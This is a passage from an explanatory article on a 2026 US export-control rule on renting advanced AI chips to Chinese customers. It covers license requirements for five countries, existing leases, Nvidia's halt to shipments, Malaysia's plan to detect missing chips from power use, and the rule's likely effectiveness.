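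BIS requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This requirement is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If a supplier found that a company like Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner on paper but was controlled by someone else, it would have to look further, though that finding alone might not settle whether the supplier needed a license.

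A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US content can normally fall outside US export law. The rule also removes this exemption when suppliers know the hardware will go to a data center with a large Chinese customer, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the controls.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which need a lot of computing power for recommendations.

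It will also be hard to police. The same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and the company renting them out may not be able to tell which its customer is doing. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, with 36,000 chips, would exceed the threshold more than a hundredfold. ByteDance wanted the chips partly for research and development, so the exception would probably cover only part of their use, if any.

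### Chips already installed and leases already signed

The rule applies to existing rentals in a limited way. A data center that was already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

The threat of future restrictions is weaker than a ban on the lease itself. BIS probably chose the threat because continuing an old lease moves no chips and changes no customer, so there is no obvious new export or transfer to license. An operator that wants to expand needs to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, but one that already has all the hardware it needs might serve its tenant until the lease ends and accept the restrictions.

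The position is clearer if an operator gives installed chips to a new Chinese customer. BIS treats that as a change of use, and the owner or operator needs a license if the customer's share exceeds the threshold. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original purchase.

Chips that an operator has ordered for a Chinese tenant but not yet received also need a license, even if the lease is months old. BIS made a conditional exception for shipments already on their way on 19 November, which must arrive by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Johnson writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses, but BIS gives that period only to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies.

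### The license requirement for five countries

The second main change is aimed at smuggling. Sellers now have to apply to BIS for a license before shipping even to genuine Malaysian buyers, so a pass-through company can no longer avoid the requirement by posing as one. The same applies in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

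Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country. The choice of the four Asian countries is easy to understand, because Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all feature in smuggling cases and Megaspeed has a large business in Indonesia. None of the best-known cases involves Brazil, so its inclusion is harder to explain.

The requirement doesn't apply to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. So Microsoft can still receive chips for its Malaysian data centers without a license under this part of the rule, as long as the exporter files the reports BIS requires. The reports should give BIS a record of which chips each American company received.

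A smuggler might try to use this exclusion through an American front company, since a company like the fake real estate firm in Tampa would be based in the United States on paper. The reports would not necessarily stop such a scheme, but they would create a trail for investigators to follow.

### One order under the new rule

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 40 GB300 racks to rent to an AI lab in Beijing. The order contains 2,880 GPUs, about as many as DePue estimates for Kimi K3, and its TPP is more than 14 times the threshold:

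40 × 72 × 60,000 = 172,800,000

In October 2026 the server maker could generally have shipped the racks without a license. Now it needs one, both because the racks are going to Malaysia and because of who will use them. BIS reviews applications for data centers with Chinese customers case by case. This is formally more lenient than its policy on Blackwell sales to China, where it refuses applications by default, so some rentals might still go ahead.

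The operator could instead tell the server maker that the racks are for Malaysian banks. If BIS approved the sale, the operator would need another license before leasing the racks to the Beijing lab. Leasing them without one would break US law even if the hardware never left Malaysia. A false statement on the original application would be a further offense.

Small changes to the order can alter the result:

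| Order | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, 40 racks for a Chinese lab | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian operator, 40 racks for local banks | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator, two racks for a Chinese lab | Yes | No, if it supplies no other Chinese company |
| US company's Malaysian data center, 40 racks for a Chinese lab | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | Yes |
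| Japanese operator in Japan, 40 racks for a Chinese lab | No | Yes |

Two GB300 racks fall below the threshold, with a combined TPP of 8.6 million, while three exceed it, with 13 million. A lab that trains abroad can still copy its finished model to China, because BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights in the same rule.

### Nvidia's halt to shipments

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia went further and told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story summarized in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Companies such as Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

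The rule doesn't require a complete halt, since BIS can grant licenses and American companies are exempt from the country requirement. Nvidia may have wanted time to work out which orders it could still fill. Nvidia also had reason to be cautious, because BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List three days before the report.

The halt shows how much power Nvidia has over the server makers that sell its chips. If it can stop deliveries to four countries, it can presumably also require server makers to refuse a named customer such as Megaspeed, though it still can't easily track one server through three resellers.

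### Malaysia's plan to look for missing chips

Malaysia has requested the names of companies that import the chips, and it plans a law that would use power consumption to detect missing chips. The two measures would work best together, because power consumption can show roughly how much hardware is running in a building, but the government can detect a gap only if it knows how much should be there.

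For a large gap, the method looks promising. If an operator had imported 136,000 chips and was running only 86,000, as one reading of the Megaspeed figures suggests, its power use would be about 60 megawatts too low at 1.25 kilowatts per chip:

136,000 × 1.25 kW = 170 MW  
86,000 × 1.25 kW ≈ 108 MW

That is too much for an inspector to overlook. But a shortfall would not prove that anyone had smuggled the chips. Chips use far less electricity when they are idle, and none while they are still in boxes, so a data center waiting for tenants could show much the same shortfall as one that had sent half its servers to China.

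A smuggler could also hide the gap by filling the building with older servers or other equipment that uses a lot of power. Power readings would have revealed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because they did not run, but would not reveal a substitution of older servers that were running.

Smaller thefts would be indistinguishable from normal variation in power use. One missing GB300 rack would reduce power use by 90 to 150 kilowatts, or about 0.1% of the total at a 100-megawatt site. The method also can't find servers that never reached a data center, such as those customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Malaysia would get better evidence by checking the chips' serial numbers, and could use the power readings to decide where to send inspectors first.

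### Will the rule work?

Moolenaar thinks the rule will help to keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Those chips were already not for sale to China, and the rule mainly applies much the same policy to renting them.

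Early evidence suggests that legitimate companies are taking the rule seriously. Moonshot reportedly abandoned its $150 million deal in Indonesia after the US announced the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Moonshot's deal would be about 1% of that. Data center operators depend on continued access to Nvidia's chips and have contracts that investigators can read, so they are much easier to deter than smugglers.

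Some of the same $12.58 billion would have paid for Nvidia chips and American servers, so the rule could also cost US companies sales, though a delayed contract may still go ahead once BIS grants a license. If the customers turn to Chinese chips instead, US companies will lose those sales and the work will continue. To limit one form of substitution, BIS made it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, but that doesn't affect factories in China that US controls can't reach.

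SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may also respond to the rule by moving training to China and running their models overseas. That would make sense under the rule, since running a model is easier to divide among small, unconnected data centers than training one. But it would increase demand for Blackwells inside China, where labs can't legally import them.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Chinese companies may rent about 800,000 H100-equivalents abroad, judging by the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals. If they replaced just a quarter of that with smuggled Blackwells, each worth 2.5 H100s, they would need 80,000:

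800,000 × 25% ÷ 2.5 = 80,000

Epoch AI's assumptions imply that smugglers brought in about 140,000 Blackwells in 2025, so smuggling would have to grow by more than half. Smugglers might not manage that, particularly if Nvidia keeps its servers out of Southeast Asia. But higher prices in China would give them a strong incentive to try, and the Qingyang documents suggest that rents there were already several times the US rate before the rule.

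The license requirement should make smuggling somewhat harder. In a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, smugglers using false records would now have to deceive BIS as well as the seller's compliance staff before the servers left. But the rule's effect depends on how well the government can check license applications.

Bureaucracy Times questions whether more licensing will solve a problem that better enforcement of the existing rules might have addressed. It also points out that the government has not said how it will measure success. This is a serious weakness, because a fall in recorded shipments to Malaysia could mean that diversion has stopped or that it has moved elsewhere.

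India appears in the shipping records that C4ADS studied but is not among the five countries. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Adding countries one at a time would still leave BIS behind the smugglers, because they can set up a company somewhere new in a few weeks.

Hidden ownership may be the hardest problem. BIS now expects suppliers to check who is behind a customer, yet it has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would help by extending Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by a listed company. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary of Megaspeed that BIS has not listed by name isn't automatically subject to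 its parent's restrictions. Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover a company whose shares are held by a friend rather than by a listed company.
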